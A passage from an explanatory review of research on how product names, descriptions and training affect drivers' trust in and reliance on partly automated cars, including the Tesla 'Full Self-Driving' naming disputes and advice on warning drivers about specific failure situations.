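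Actual reliability made a much larger difference, with average trust of 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 in the three groups. Some of that difference may come from the description, because the text before each trip truthfully told people how reliable the car was. The groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions, which fits perfectly calibrated trust but is weak evidence for it. People chose correctly on 98% of trips because they could see for themselves whether there was a pedestrian, so their choices would have matched the suggestions about as often if they had ignored them altogether.

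Changing a system's name can have a larger effect than rewording its description, especially when the training matches the name. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) introduced 90 people to the same partly automated car under one of two invented names. Half learned to use "AutonoDrive" in an upbeat session about its abilities and convenience, and the other half learned to use "DriveAssist" in a more cautious one. All of them then drove the car. Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users AAA finds* reports some of the answers they gave afterwards.

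| After the drive | "AutonoDrive" | "DriveAssist" |
|---|---|---|
| The system would make them more comfortable eating at the wheel | 65% | 27% |
| It would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| The name makes the system sound more capable than it is | 42% | 11% |

With about 45 people per group, the 38-point gap on eating is far too large to be due to chance. One drive did not remove the effect, even though many "AutonoDrive" drivers had noticed that the name was exaggerated. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the training, and people who say they would feel comfortable using a phone may not actually use one.

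Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, isolated the effect of the names better. He surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone, asking each what they thought was safe to do while using two of five real systems, which he identified by name but not by manufacturer. According to InsideEVs' article *IIHS*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". With about 800 answers per name, differences this large are not due to chance. But "Autopilot" was already famous, so some respondents were probably thinking of Tesla's cars and videos of people riding in them, and not just of what the word means.

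The maker's reputation may therefore explain part of a name's effect, as the survey by Cui and colleagues also suggests. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, on which Kraus and colleagues based their comparison of brand and reliability information, may help explain when this happens. In this model, people who are willing and able to think hard about a claim weigh the evidence, while others rely on cues such as a familiar brand. A good test report should then matter most to careful readers and a respected brand to everyone else, which could be one reason experiments on brands disagree.

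Regulators and customers have also challenged Tesla's product names. In October 2026, the company renamed "Full Self-Driving" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany had called the old name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to help win approval there. In the United States, the product is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, stopped American drivers who accuse Tesla of false advertising from suing as a class. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's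 website. It did not decide whether the advertising misled them. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

### What to tell a driver

An introduction can give a partly automated car's true failure rate, but this is of limited use to new drivers. Suppose the car fails at random, once every 1,000 km on average, and the driver has to take over. Someone who drives 200 km a week has a 45% chance (e^−0.8) of getting through the first four weeks without a failure. Nearly half of such drivers would then have a month of evidence that seems to contradict the true rate. Drivers also can't use the rate to work out when to be careful, and nobody can be equally alert for all 1,000 km.

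Telling drivers the specific situations in which a car's automation fails lets them use it without ignoring the road. In Beggiato and Krems' experiment, correctly informed drivers trusted the cruise control more with each drive and still turned their attention to the road when a difficult situation approached. Using the automation and ignoring the road are separate choices, and praise for the system probably encourages both. A warning about specific situations can discourage drivers from ignoring the road without discouraging them from using the system, whereas a general warning may just persuade them to leave it off.

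Under-reliance is still a risk. In the warehouse study, the younger adults who had learned how an alarm can fail depended on it least at first, although they expected it to work well. If Realtime Technologies reports the direction of the effect correctly, Körber and colleagues' cautious group also took over unnecessarily more often, and an unnecessary tap on the brakes can be dangerous on a busy motorway. Under-reliance matters more when the driver is safer with the automation than without it. Similarly, accepting more advice helps only people who are worse at the task than their aid.

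The evidence that too many warnings do no lasting damage comes from people who kept using the cruise control in a simulator regardless of what they had read. Car owners might leave the system off after reading the same warnings, so Beggiato's advice that more information is better in the long run is safer for systems that people have to use. A short list of real faults and a supervised first drive would lower that risk, and people learn most in the first few drives.

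Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of faults they rarely encounter, for instance on the car's display. The advice follows from the finding that drivers forget faults they don't encounter, but neither of his studies tested such reminders. In Nkusi and colleagues' experiment, reminders before each drive did not prevent late reactions, perhaps because they named no particular danger. Specific reminders might work better, especially if the car gave them just before the relevant kind of junction or roadworks. But a driver who sees the same warning fifty times without encountering the fault has in effect had fifty false alarms, and might also learn to discount the warning, as the warehouse managers did with false alarms within an hour. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give drivers the same introduction, vary only the reminders, and stage the rare fault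 after several weeks of uneventful driving.
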